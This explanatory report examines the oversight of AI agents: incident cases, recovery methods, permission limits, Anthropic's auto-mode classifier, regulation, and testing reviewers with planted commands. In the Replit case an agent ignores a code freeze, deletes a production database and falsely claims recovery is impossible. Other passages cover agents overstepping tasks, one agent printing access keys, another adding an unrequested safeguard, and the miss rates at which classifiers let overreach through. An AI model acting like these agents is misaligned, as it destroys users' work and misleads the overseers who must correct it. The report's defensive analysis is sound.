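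Every five minutes, Google's data centre cooling AI collected readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It then chose the actions that would use the least energy without breaking a set of safety constraints. According to Cooling Post, the data centre's local control system verified these actions before carrying them out. ITOps Times reports that the design had eight safety mechanisms in all and that operators continued to supervise the AI. Operators could also take over if an action seemed too risky, according to ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI*.

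This system is much easier to take over than a general-purpose agent with a command line. The AI could only adjust cooling equipment, and it did so once every five minutes. An agent that acts every 20 seconds takes 15 actions in that time. The local control system was also still in place, so operators could return to equipment they knew.

However, when the AI only made recommendations, the operators carried out the changes themselves, which gave them regular practice. They had less to do once the AI took direct control. The announcement reported energy savings, which don't show how well an operator would run the cooling by hand after several years of watching the AI do it.

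### When an agent wrongly says the data is gone

Stopping an agent and finishing its task does not undo the damage it has already done. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a software development platform. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to make further changes without explicit permission. The agent deleted the app's production database anyway. It then told him that a *rollback*, which returns a system to an earlier saved version, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database.

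The agent's claim that nobody could reverse the deletion was wrong. LatestLY (2025) reproduces a later post in which Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". Analytics India Magazine reported the agent's claim as fact and offered the agent's own logs as confirmation.

Other accounts agree that the data was recovered but differ on how. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while an interview with Replit's chief executive, quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit. According to Fortune, Lemkin suspected that the agent had either invented its answer or not known about the available options.

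Whatever the reason, a false statement of this kind can make a recoverable loss permanent. Someone who believes it may stop looking while the last good backup expires, or build a new database over the remains of the old one. Vanlightly, a software engineer, points out that Lemkin got his data back because he ignored the agent's advice. PocketOS spent a weekend not knowing that its provider still had copies of its data.

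The person in charge of recovery should therefore check what still exists with the backup system or the provider, which are more reliable sources than the agent. Restoring the data to a separate copy first is safest, because the original stays unchanged if the attempt fails or the backup is older than expected.

A successful rollback can also remove work that people wanted to keep. Replit's rollback covers the user's edits, the agent's edits, database changes and the conversation with the AI, according to a description quoted by The Stack (2025). If the agent deletes data at noon and nobody notices until five, rolling back to noon also discards five hours of good work. Replit responded to the incident by separating development databases from production ones, improving its rollback system and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan.

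### Keeping a change reversible for longer

Companies can lengthen the intervention window in advance. With *delayed deletion*, a delete command makes the data unavailable immediately, but the service erases it only after a waiting period. If that period is seven days, someone who notices a mistaken deletion on the third day can still cancel it.

In the disk run, delayed deletion would conflict with the agent's task because the archive would keep taking up 90 GB for seven days, leaving the disk too full. An agent told to free up space might then empty the holding folder to finish the job, so its account must not have permission to do that. The company also has to pay for extra storage during those seven days.

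*Separate backups* are copies that the agent's credentials can't change or delete. They protect against more kinds of mistakes than delayed deletion does, including an agent overwriting data without deleting anything. But they only help if someone notices the mistake before the last good backup expires. Suppose a company backs up its data every night and keeps each backup for 14 days. On 1 March, an agent rounds thousands of prices incorrectly. If someone notices on 10 March, the backup from the night before the mistake is still there. By 20 March, every remaining backup contains the wrong prices.

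Even on 10 March, restoring the whole database would erase nine days of orders. The engineer would do better to restore the backup as a separate database and copy only the prices into the live one. Restoring 2 TB at 200 MB per second takes almost three hours, which the company should include in the time it needs to act.

*Staged rollout* limits how much damage a mistake can do before anyone sees it. Suppose an agent changes a setting on 400 servers, and the new setting makes each server crash after 20 minutes. If the agent changes all of them at once, all 400 crash. If it changes four and waits 30 minutes before continuing, only those four crash at first, and someone has ten minutes to stop the agent before it changes the other 396.

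Ten minutes may be too short, since the response to the deleted volume in an earlier example took 16 minutes. The company could wait an hour between stages, or have the rollout stop automatically when a server crashes, which would give a person as long as they need to investigate. Staging doesn't help with a fault that appears only after a week, and a single database can't receive a change one per cent at a time. Staging also means running two versions side by side, which can itself cause problems, as Knight Capital's one outdated server did.

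Finally, keeping an earlier version lets engineers roll back for as long as that version still works with the rest of the system. Suppose an agent installs new database software that can read the old data format, then converts all the data to a new format that the old software can't read. After the conversion, going back to the old software is no longer enough to undo the change. If the agent waits a week before converting the data, engineers can return to the old software during that week. As with "commit confirmed", the earlier version also has to be safe to return to, and the old code on Knight's servers wasn't.

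### Letting an agent repair the damage

Agents could also help undo harm. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that relying on people to repair every mistake won't be practical as agents become more autonomous. In its main example, an agent installs a software update that turns out to be malicious, and the computer becomes part of an attack on other systems. Disconnecting the computer from the network is fast, restoring a trusted backup is more thorough, and wiping the disk and replacing every password is the most thorough of the three.

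The researchers collected 1,130 comparisons between pairs of written plans to find out what people want from a recovery. People tended to favour quick, narrowly targeted plans, even at the expense of thoroughness or preventing a recurrence. But when two people judged the same pair, they agreed only slightly more often than chance, and the researchers interpret this as a real difference in priorities.

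They then built BackBench, a test of 50 tasks in which an agent starts from a computer that is already in a harmful state and has either 15 or 50 steps to put things right. The tasks include recovering files, dealing with exposed personal data and removing malicious programs. One version of the agent, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked as usual. In another, the model wrote ten recovery plans, and a small model trained on the human comparisons chose one. The researchers estimate from people's judgements of the results that people would prefer the second version's recovery 67 per cent of the time.

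This shows that choosing among several plans produces recoveries people like better, at least with a model from 2025. It doesn't show how often the agent restored what was lost, because people only compared one recovery with another. The test also begins after the harm is detected, so it leaves out the hours or months that detection can take.

The study participants' preference for quick fixes also deserves some caution, because they judged descriptions of other people's problems and wouldn't have to live with the result. If an intruder has entered a server, closing the malicious program is fast and targeted, but it may leave a stolen password in use. For a production system, it makes sense for an agent to propose several recoveries and for someone responsible for the system to choose one. The agent should also work on a copy if possible, since a mistaken repair can destroy the evidence or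 the last good data.

### Effects that no rollback reaches

In one BackBench task, an agent posts a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a company-wide chat channel instead of the accountants' private one. The agent can delete the message and post it in the right place, but it can't make people forget what they have read. Similarly, a company can't undo the exposure of customer records that an intruder has copied. It can replace a leaked password to prevent further use, but that doesn't reverse what the intruder has already done with it.

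Physical damage is similar. If an agent enters the wrong set point and a pump runs dry, restoring the old value won't repair the pump. Returning a cold store to the right temperature won't save vaccines that have already spoiled. Backups can't reverse an injury or give customers back the time they lose while a service is down. Li and colleagues acknowledge that sometimes recovery can only limit the consequences.

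Delaying the action gives people a chance to prevent some of these effects, just as delayed deletion gives them a chance to keep data. An e-mail system can hold messages the agent sends for ten minutes, and a bank can hold payments the agent makes until the evening, so that a person can cancel them. A valve that has to open immediately can't be delayed, so the protection has to be in place before the agent acts, for example a mechanical limit on how far the valve can open.

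## Automated checks and permission limits that work without a person

A mechanical limit on a valve works even when nobody is watching the plant. Software can similarly block certain actions, no matter what the agent tries or its user requests. A company can also have another AI model review each permitted action before it runs. Both methods work at the agent's speed, so neither needs a person to notice anything within the intervention window.

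### Permissions that fit the task

Under the principle of *least privilege*, security engineers give an account only the rights its task requires. In the disk run, only an approval prompt protected the archive from the agent. If the agent's account could delete only temporary files and cached downloads, the operating system would refuse to delete the archive even after the engineer clicked "allow". The run would end with the disk 83 per cent full, and a person would have to free the rest of the space needed.

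*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), joint guidance from cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, recommends strict least privilege and advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access. In one of its examples, a company lets an agent write anywhere on its computers' disks so that it can install software patches. When an employee asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, it deletes the logs. The agent couldn't have deleted them if its account could write only to the folders that patches change.

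A credential can allow more than the task it was created for. PocketOS's founder had created a token for managing web domains, but it could also delete volumes. A company can find such extra permissions by trying forbidden actions with the credential on a test system. The agencies also warn against checking permissions only when a system starts, because an agent can then keep using rights it should have lost.

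Separate test and production systems stop a mistake in one from reaching the other, as long as an agent in the test system can't find production credentials. Each system should therefore have its own accounts, and the production database should reject the test accounts.

Least privilege doesn't prevent an agent from doing harm with the rights it needs. An agent that updates prices can enter the wrong ones. But the database can enforce its own rules, for example by refusing negative prices or any request that changes more than 500 prices at once.

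### Why an instruction isn't a limit

A user can also write "never delete backups" in the prompt. Other text the model has read can outweigh that instruction, and nothing blocks the command if the model issues it anyway. The instruction can also drop out of the model's context, as it probably did when Summer Yue's agent deleted her e-mail. Anthropic's *Permission modes* warns that Claude Code can lose a boundary stated in conversation when it condenses the text, and recommends a deny rule, which the software enforces, "for a hard guarantee".

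Clear instructions are still worth writing because they make overreach less likely, but they don't rule it out. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the rate at which Claude Code overstepped its task rose from 0 to 17.1 per cent when researchers removed an explicit statement of what the user had authorised. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), three models that were told to require approval before any dangerous action still permitted 78 per cent of the dangerous actions in the test.

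Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested a one-page file of rules alongside an enforced gate, a program that refuses forbidden requests before they reach a simulated service. Agents attempted something forbidden in 5 of 90 steps behind the gate, three times without the rules file and twice with it. The gate blocked every attempt. Forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of another 45 runs, which used a neutral file and no gate.

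All five blocked attempts came from one agent, and five are too few to show whether the rules made a difference. Because of a set-up mistake, Dhuri also never ran these tests with the rules file but without the gate. The experiment shows that the gate worked, but not how much protection the file would have given by itself.

The file also made one agent worse at ordinary work. One rule required a safeguard against processing the same request twice, which wasn't part of the tasks, while another required agents to do exactly what the task specified. OpenAI's Codex added the safeguard, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0 to 67.7 per cent. The other three agents followed the task, and their scores hardly changed.

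Enforced limits can have gaps too. Dhuri accidentally left access keys for four AI companies where every agent could read them, and one agent printed all four keys. No agent used a key that wasn't its own, but an agent on a company's servers might find a key to something more important.

### What strict limits cost

Companies often give agents broad permissions because narrow ones hinder their work. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, August 2026) measured this effect by running 12 combinations of a model and its agent software on 89 command-line tasks, three times each, first with full administrator rights and then under stricter policies.

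Under the strictest policy, the agents could reach only approved internet addresses, could write to only a few folders, and could not gain administrator rights. The operating system enforced these limits, and nobody told the agents about them in advance.

Every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16 to 167 per cent. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest increase in cost, so a company that compares agents only by success rate could pay much more than it expected.

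Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbids. Leaving those out, success rates fell by 2.4 to 13.5 points. On the 82 tasks that were still possible, the agents rarely gave up when they met a refusal:

| Outcome on the 82 possible tasks | Full rights | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
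| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

A company that tightens an agent's permissions may therefore have to allow more time for each run and check the finished work more carefully. It also has reason to look for gaps in the permissions, because an agent that is refused one action may try another that its account allows, including one nobody meant to allow.

Companies can predict much of the drop in agents' success rate that permission limits cause. Davidovich and colleagues ran each task's known solution under the strictest policy. On the 50 tasks where that solution still worked, the agents' success rate barely changed, from 73.8 to 71.8 per cent. On 32 others, where the researchers had to write a new solution, the rate fell from 70.3 to 54.5 per cent. A company could run last month's maintenance scripts from the agent's new account to see which ones fail.

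The study measured the drawbacks of limits but not how much harm they prevent. The tasks also ran on disposable machines, so the results can't show how much harm a delayed repair does when customers are waiting.

### How Anthropic's classifier decides

Permissions can't cover every case, because the same action may be right in one task and wrong in another. Claude Code now usually starts in auto mode, in which a classifier checks whether an action fits what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design as of March 2026.

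Fixed rules allow certain routine actions, such as reading a file, without review. A separate model, the classifier, reviews most other actions, including most shell commands. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the results because they may contain hostile text.

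In the disk run, the classifier would get a request to free up disk space and a command that deletes a directory, but not the description that misled the engineer, "old archive files, safe to remove". Under Claude Code's current rules, the classifier should block commands that irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session, so it would probably stop the deletion.

But if the engineer had written "delete archive_old", the classifier would probably allow the deletion, because the engineer had named both the action and the target. The classifier checks whether the user authorised an action, and it cannot detect that the backup software still needs the files.

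The review has two stages. In the first, a model runs a fast check that outputs only "block" or "allow" and is biased towards blocking. If the output is "block", the same model reasons through the case and makes the final decision.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower check removes almost all of the false alarms, cutting needless interruptions from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but it lets through more of the harmful actions that the fast check would have stopped. Most programmers would probably accept the extra misses to avoid the interruptions. A company whose agent can delete customer data might prefer to use the fast check alone and have a person review whatever it blocks.

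When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user was available, the March version ended the run, but Claude Code now lets the agent continue without the blocked action. Claude Code also blocks an action if the classifier fails to return a verdict.

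The person who takes over will often be reviewing a false alarm. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions and 10 overreaching ones. At Anthropic's error rates, the classifier blocks 40 of the harmless actions and about eight of the overreaching ones, so about five out of six blocks are mistakes. Someone who keeps seeing false alarms may start approving blocked actions without checking them.

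### Why the error rates differ so much

The 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The actions came from Anthropic employees' sessions, where someone had refused them or flagged them afterwards. The collection therefore excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to recognise.

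In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change. The classifier treated this as permission to run a command that overwrites the code's shared history, though the user hadn't mentioned doing that.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of situation with 128 specially written requests for operations work. In each, the user's goal was clear, but the exact target, the possible extent of the damage or the level of risk was not. The agent's responses contained 253 state-changing actions, and auto mode missed 81 per cent of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

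Part of the difference comes from what each test counts. More than a third of the 253 actions were of kinds that auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. The classifier still missed 70 per cent of the overreaching actions among the 160 it reviewed, and blocked 32 per cent of the acceptable ones, so most of the difference from Anthropic's figures remains. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the different workload and don't regard their result as contradicting Anthropic's.

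Other tests give different figures again:

| What the classifier had to catch | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands planted in the tester study | 11% |
| Overreaching actions from real sessions | 17% |
| Overreaching actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% |
| Artificial attacks, before and after improvements | 12%, then 7% |

The last row comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that worked with Anthropic on the tests. Anthropic improved the classifier after seeing some of the attacks, and Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Those attacks were deliberate, so the 7 per cent doesn't apply to ordinary mistakes either.

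The share of overreaching actions that the classifier misses at a company depends on the company's mix of tasks. Suppose it misses 17 per cent of them in clear tasks and 81 per cent in ambiguous ones. If one overreaching action in 20 comes from an ambiguous task, the classifier misses about 20 per cent overall. If half do, it misses 49 per cent. Ambiguous requests are common in operations work, and agents regularly overstep when they receive them, according to *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026). Writing "delete the log files in /tmp/build older than seven days" instead of "clean up the logs" helps both the agent and its reviewer.

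The March and April figures are also for an older classifier. Claude Code now uses a newer model by default and gives it more information, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work. Nobody has published a repeat of the test with ambiguous tasks, so it isn't clear how much the 81 per cent has improved.

### Judging a command by its effects

A classifier that reads only a command's text can miss what the command will do, just as a person can when approving "python3 setup.py". *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer called Caper that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. A model then reads a short report of which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it tried to make. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the previous state.

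The researchers compared several reviewers on 682 tasks, each designed so that an agent could easily cause harm. Without any reviewer, 19.7 per cent of the tasks ended in harm. Auto mode reduced this to 14.8 per cent and Caper to 6.7 per cent, though the two used different agent software. When Caper replaced the classifier inside Claude Code, the figure was 10.0 per cent. The study used models from other companies for both the agent and the classifier, so its results are better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product that Anthropic sells.

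Showing a model the effects of a command also reduced false alarms. In a second set of tasks, each harmful command was paired with a harmless one with identical text. The model blocked 62 per cent of the harmless commands when it had to predict their effects, but only 1 per cent when it was shown the observed effects.

This method works best for changes inside one machine. Caper can't undo a request that has reached a cloud provider, so it blocks outside connections during the trial. It could report that a command tried to contact the provider, but it couldn't test what deleting a volume would do. The company needs the provider to offer either a preview of the deletion or a period in which to reverse it.

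### What limits and a reviewer do together

Suppose agents take 9,000 state-changing actions a month, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being destructive. If permission limits stop nine out of ten destructive actions, and a reviewer checks the rest, the chance that at least one gets through in a month is:

| | No reviewer | Reviewer misses 17% | Reviewer misses 81% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Broad permissions** | 59% | 14% | 52% |
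| **Limits stop nine in ten** | 8.6% | 1.5% | 7.0% |

The limits help more than a weak reviewer does, and they still help when the reviewer is good. The calculation assumes that the reviewer is just as good at catching the actions that get past the limits. The reviewer may catch fewer of these, because they use permissions the agent is supposed to have and may look more legitimate.

The reviewer also has to cover every run. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents.

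### When a person should still decide

Anthropic's advice seems to conflict with its own evidence. In its August study, the classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than the testers did. Yet in the same announcement, Anthropic recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In March, it had written that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of such systems.

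The advice makes sense if careful review is very different from the testers' task of answering prompts while coding. An engineer who spends 20 minutes on a single database migration has a much better chance of finding a mistake. But Anthropic hasn't published a catch rate for people who review this way, so the advice rests on a reasonable but unmeasured assumption.

People can spend 20 minutes on each review only if reviews are rare. If a company's agents send 2,000 prompts a week, reviewing them all at that pace would take about 667 hours. If permission limits and a classifier handle everything except 12 production changes, the reviews would take four hours. The joint guidance also reserves human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*.

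Yan's experiment showed, however, that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough by itself. Firm rules worked better. In the group that wrote rules beforehand, 16 rules each banned a type of action, and they blocked all 31 overreaching actions they covered, while people approved most of the overreaching actions that the assistant asked about. Participants in every group reported high control, so such reports are poor evidence of actual control.

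The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the agent. For a deletion, this could include which programs recently used the files and when a restore from backup last succeeded. The reviewer should form an opinion before seeing the classifier's verdict, because a verdict that is usually right may discourage further checking. Asking for approval of a whole change may also help, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands.

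Finally, the change must be able to wait until someone who knows the system is back at work, as deleting an old database can. Switching to a standby server during an outage is too urgent for that, so the company should decide beforehand when the agent may do it and have software enforce those conditions.

If a company can't give reviewers the time and information they need, an extra approval prompt will add little protection. The company would do better to remove the agent's permission to take the action. An agent that never needs to delete a production database shouldn't have an account that can, and without that access there are no deletion requests to review.

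## What the rules require and how oversight can be tested

Some organisations will have to assign a person to oversee an AI system, whether or not human oversight is the best safeguard. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, and several governments recommend it for agents. Few of these rules require anyone to show that the person can prevent harm, but companies can test this themselves.

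### What the AI Act asks of logs and people

The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops an AI system, from the *deployer*, which uses it. In the European Commission's online text, Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The article lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as facial images. Zhao and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify which records would show whether a particular claim is true, such as a claim that a person approved every deletion.

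*Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to override or reverse the output and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

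The stop procedure must halt the system "in a safe state". An agent that stops halfway through a database migration may not meet that requirement.

*Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

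Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Six months can be too short. Anthropic took about seven months to discover that one of its models had entered another organisation's systems in January 2026, and a company that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have had the records from that time.

Article 26 is mainly about who the overseer is. Article 14 comes closer to requiring results, because people must be able to oversee the system *effectively*. But neither article sets a minimum catch rate, a maximum response time or a test. A deployer could appoint a trained engineer with full authority who still misses most dangerous commands. A regulator might argue that nobody can effectively oversee such a system, but would need evidence of the misses.

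*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that an organisational chart is not an oversight control. It calls for a named reviewer, the decisions that person may take, the events that trigger an intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Of these, only the record can show whether an intervention worked.

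None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendments are now in force, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure. For AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028.

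### Which infrastructure counts as high-risk

Most agents that manage servers and databases will probably fall outside these duties. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) set two conditions for critical infrastructure. The system must be intended as a *safety component*, which directly protects the infrastructure from failures that could injure people or physically damage property. An EU country must also have officially designated the organisation using the system as critical.

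The draft excludes systems that only inform staff, improve efficiency or protect against cyberattacks. The examples below come from the draft and from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page.

| | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and data centres | Controls fire alarms | Handles trouble tickets or optimises the network |
| Roads | Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Analyses traffic flow but changes nothing |
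| Water and gas | Measures pressure in the drinking-water supply | Predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance |
| Electricity | Detects anomalies to support decisions about load, stability or shutdowns | Forecasts demand, or warns of a likely outage as one precaution among several |

The PocketOS agent would not have qualified, because it had no safety function and the draft doesn't count non-physical harm, such as the loss of three months of bookings. An agent that emptied a cloud provider's DNS entries could stop thousands of services and probably still not qualify, because its purpose would be to run the network rather than physically protect it.

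Agents that control machinery are harder to classify. Suppose an agent adjusts the pressure in a water main to save electricity, and a wrong setting could burst the pipe. The draft excludes systems that only optimise performance. But according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the Commission also recognises that a system can be a safety component if its failure would endanger health, safety or property, whatever its purpose. The critical-infrastructure part of the draft lists only protective functions, so the two passages seem to lead to different answers. Under the draft, companies should also consider whether an independent backup would prevent the harm, so a mechanical pressure limit would count in favour of excluding the agent.

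In some of the electricity examples, the Commission places a system outside the high-risk category partly because a person checks its output. One system detects anomalies for an operator to examine, and the Commission concludes that it only enriches the operator's decisions. That may be reasonable if the operator has other good sources of information. But Article 14 doesn't apply to systems outside the category, so nobody has to show that the operator would notice a wrong or missing warning.

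### What governments recommend for agents

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its counterparts in Australia and other countries wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which covers systems that control physical equipment. They advise against letting AI actively control such equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can grow before operators notice them. They add that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems.

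The agencies also say operators should learn to check an AI system's output against other sources, such as a vibration sensor or their own senses, and should keep the skills to run the plant by hand. If the AI falls below a performance or safety threshold, they advise returning the plant to conventional automation or manual control. They also recommend testing the AI system extensively, first away from production and later with real hardware. But they describe no comparable test of how often operators catch its errors, and all of their advice is voluntary.

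According to Cybersecurity Dive, the joint guidance on agents from ASD's ACSC and its partners calls for human approval of actions where a mistake would do serious damage, such as system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. In its summary, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) tells organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* adds a criterion for Australian government agencies to identify "effective human oversight", but most of the steps it lists are processes, such as reviews at key stages and documented escalation routes.

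Singapore goes furthest towards checking that human oversight works. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action. It also recommends training overseers to recognise common failures and regularly auditing whether their oversight is still effective. However, it leaves organisations to design the audit and set the pass mark themselves.

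Singapore also hosted the meeting that led to a separate research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026). Its companion report includes interruptibility and human oversight among ten principles for managing agents. They note that the practices and evidence behind these principles vary considerably in maturity.

| | Must someone assign a person? | Must someone show that the person is effective? |
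|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The system must allow effective oversight, but the Act sets no test of the person |
| CISA and partners | Recommended for active control and critical decisions | No, although operators should keep their manual skills |
| Joint guidance on agents | Recommended for costly mistakes | No specific test |
| Singapore's framework | Recommended at significant checkpoints | Recommended, through regular audits |

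### Green's case against oversight rules

In his 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight. Some restricted decisions made solely by a computer, some stressed that officials could override the computer, and others required "meaningful" human input.

Green argues that all three approaches rely on people to judge when an algorithm is wrong, which they usually can't do. In the experiments and field studies the article reviews, people struggled with this task. They followed bad advice, and when they overrode the algorithm, they often made the answer worse. Explaining the algorithm's reasoning did not reliably help.

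The second part of the argument is that an agency can cite an oversight rule to justify buying a tool that would otherwise look too unreliable, on the grounds that a person will catch its errors. The rule also shifts responsibility from those who chose the tool to the official at the end of the process. On this view, a weak oversight rule can be worse than none, because without it the agency would have had to defend the tool on its merits.

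The evidence comes mostly from decisions about people, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. There is no agreed right answer when those decisions are made, whereas an engineer can sometimes check whether a database is in use. But engineers often don't check, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the clearly dangerous commands. Green's first point therefore seems to hold for routine approval prompts, though it is less certain for careful review of a single change.

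Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites Green in making a similar complaint, that current rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can.

### Who takes the blame

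The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone*, which Passi and Singh borrow. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over the system takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. The control room light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it, but operators took it to mean the valve was shut. Many early accounts blamed the operators' mistakes, but the display had misled them. An engineer who approves a deletion labelled "safe to remove" is in much the same situation.

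In a more recent dispute, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an AWS service had been down for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The newspaper's sources said the agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error" (misconfigured access controls), not AI. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking AWS spending, in one region. Amazon added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. The company argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

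The two accounts are largely compatible, because an agent can choose a destructive action and a badly configured role can allow it. Amazon is right that tighter permissions would have stopped a person as well. But an engineer fixing a small problem by hand may be less likely to choose to delete the whole environment, so the agent's role still matters.

Amazon hasn't published the details needed to judge whether the engineer was a moral crumple zone, including who set up the role, whether the engineer knew how much it allowed, and whether Kiro showed a prompt before the deletion. Amazon responded by changing its own controls, which suggests that they had been part of the problem, even though the term "user error" suggests that one person was at fault.

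### Why keep the duty at all

Governments should require permission limits and backups first, but there are good reasons to require human oversight too, even if it often fails and the overseer gets the blame.

A named person or team has to answer for what an agent does. Otherwise, the developer can blame the customer's settings and the customer can blame the model. Naming a person is fair only if that person has the authority to change the settings or switch the agent off. For an agent on production systems, that person will more often be the head of operations than the engineer on the night shift.

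People affected by an agent also need someone who can reverse its decisions. If an agent cuts off a street's electricity because of a faulty sensor, a resident who phones the utility needs to reach somebody who can overrule the agent. The person who answers may have had no chance to prevent the outage but can still shorten it.

The duty can also lead to better products. A provider that has to make oversight possible must build a stop procedure that works, and customers can refuse to buy an agent without one. This pressure depends on customers or regulators asking for evidence, because if they accept a signed form, the easiest way to comply is to collect signatures. Green's proposal to require evidence in advance would suit this duty well, and companies already have several ways to gather that evidence.

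### Planting dangerous requests

Anthropic planted one dangerous command in each tester's session, but a company can test its reviewers this way throughout the year. The software has to block a planted command even if the reviewer approves it. It should also reveal the test as soon as the reviewer has answered, because an engineer might otherwise start repairing an undamaged database.

Airports have tested screeners this way for decades. With *threat image projection*, an X-ray machine inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the machine displays a message that the threat was artificial. It also reports misses. The airport gets a record of how screeners perform during ordinary work, and screeners see threats more often than they would from real smuggling alone.

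In 2005 Hofer and Schwaninger examined whether these records could be used to judge individual screeners. They concluded that airports need to pool data over time, because a screener sees too few artificial threats for a short record to be reliable. They also recommended using a large, representative set of images and adjusting for difficulty, since a gun is easier to recognise from the side than end-on. Meuter and Lacherez later used such records to study working conditions and found that detection was worse when bags came quickly and shifts were longer.

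Test results for the oversight of agents also need to be pooled. If a reviewer blocks 8 of 10 planted commands, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 44 to 97 per cent. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71 to 87 per cent. A team of five that receives two planted commands a week needs almost a year to reach 100, and even then has only about 20 for each person. The pooled results are therefore useful for judging the team's oversight as a whole, but are a poor basis for ranking its members.

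In government tests of American airports, undercover staff tried to carry dangerous objects or imitations through checkpoints. The results show how much detection depends on what the testers plant. The US General Accounting Office reported in 2000 that screeners had missed 13 per cent of the objects in 1978 and 20 per cent in 1987, and that detection fell significantly as the tests became more realistic. In 2015 ABC News reported that investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons through in 67 of 70 attempts.

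These percentages aren't comparable with each other or with results from projected images. An undercover tester can get past an X-ray screener, a metal detector or a careless search, so a checkpoint could do well on projected images and still let most testers through. Similarly, a company's catch rate at the approval prompt can be high, but it doesn't cover actions that never produce a prompt.

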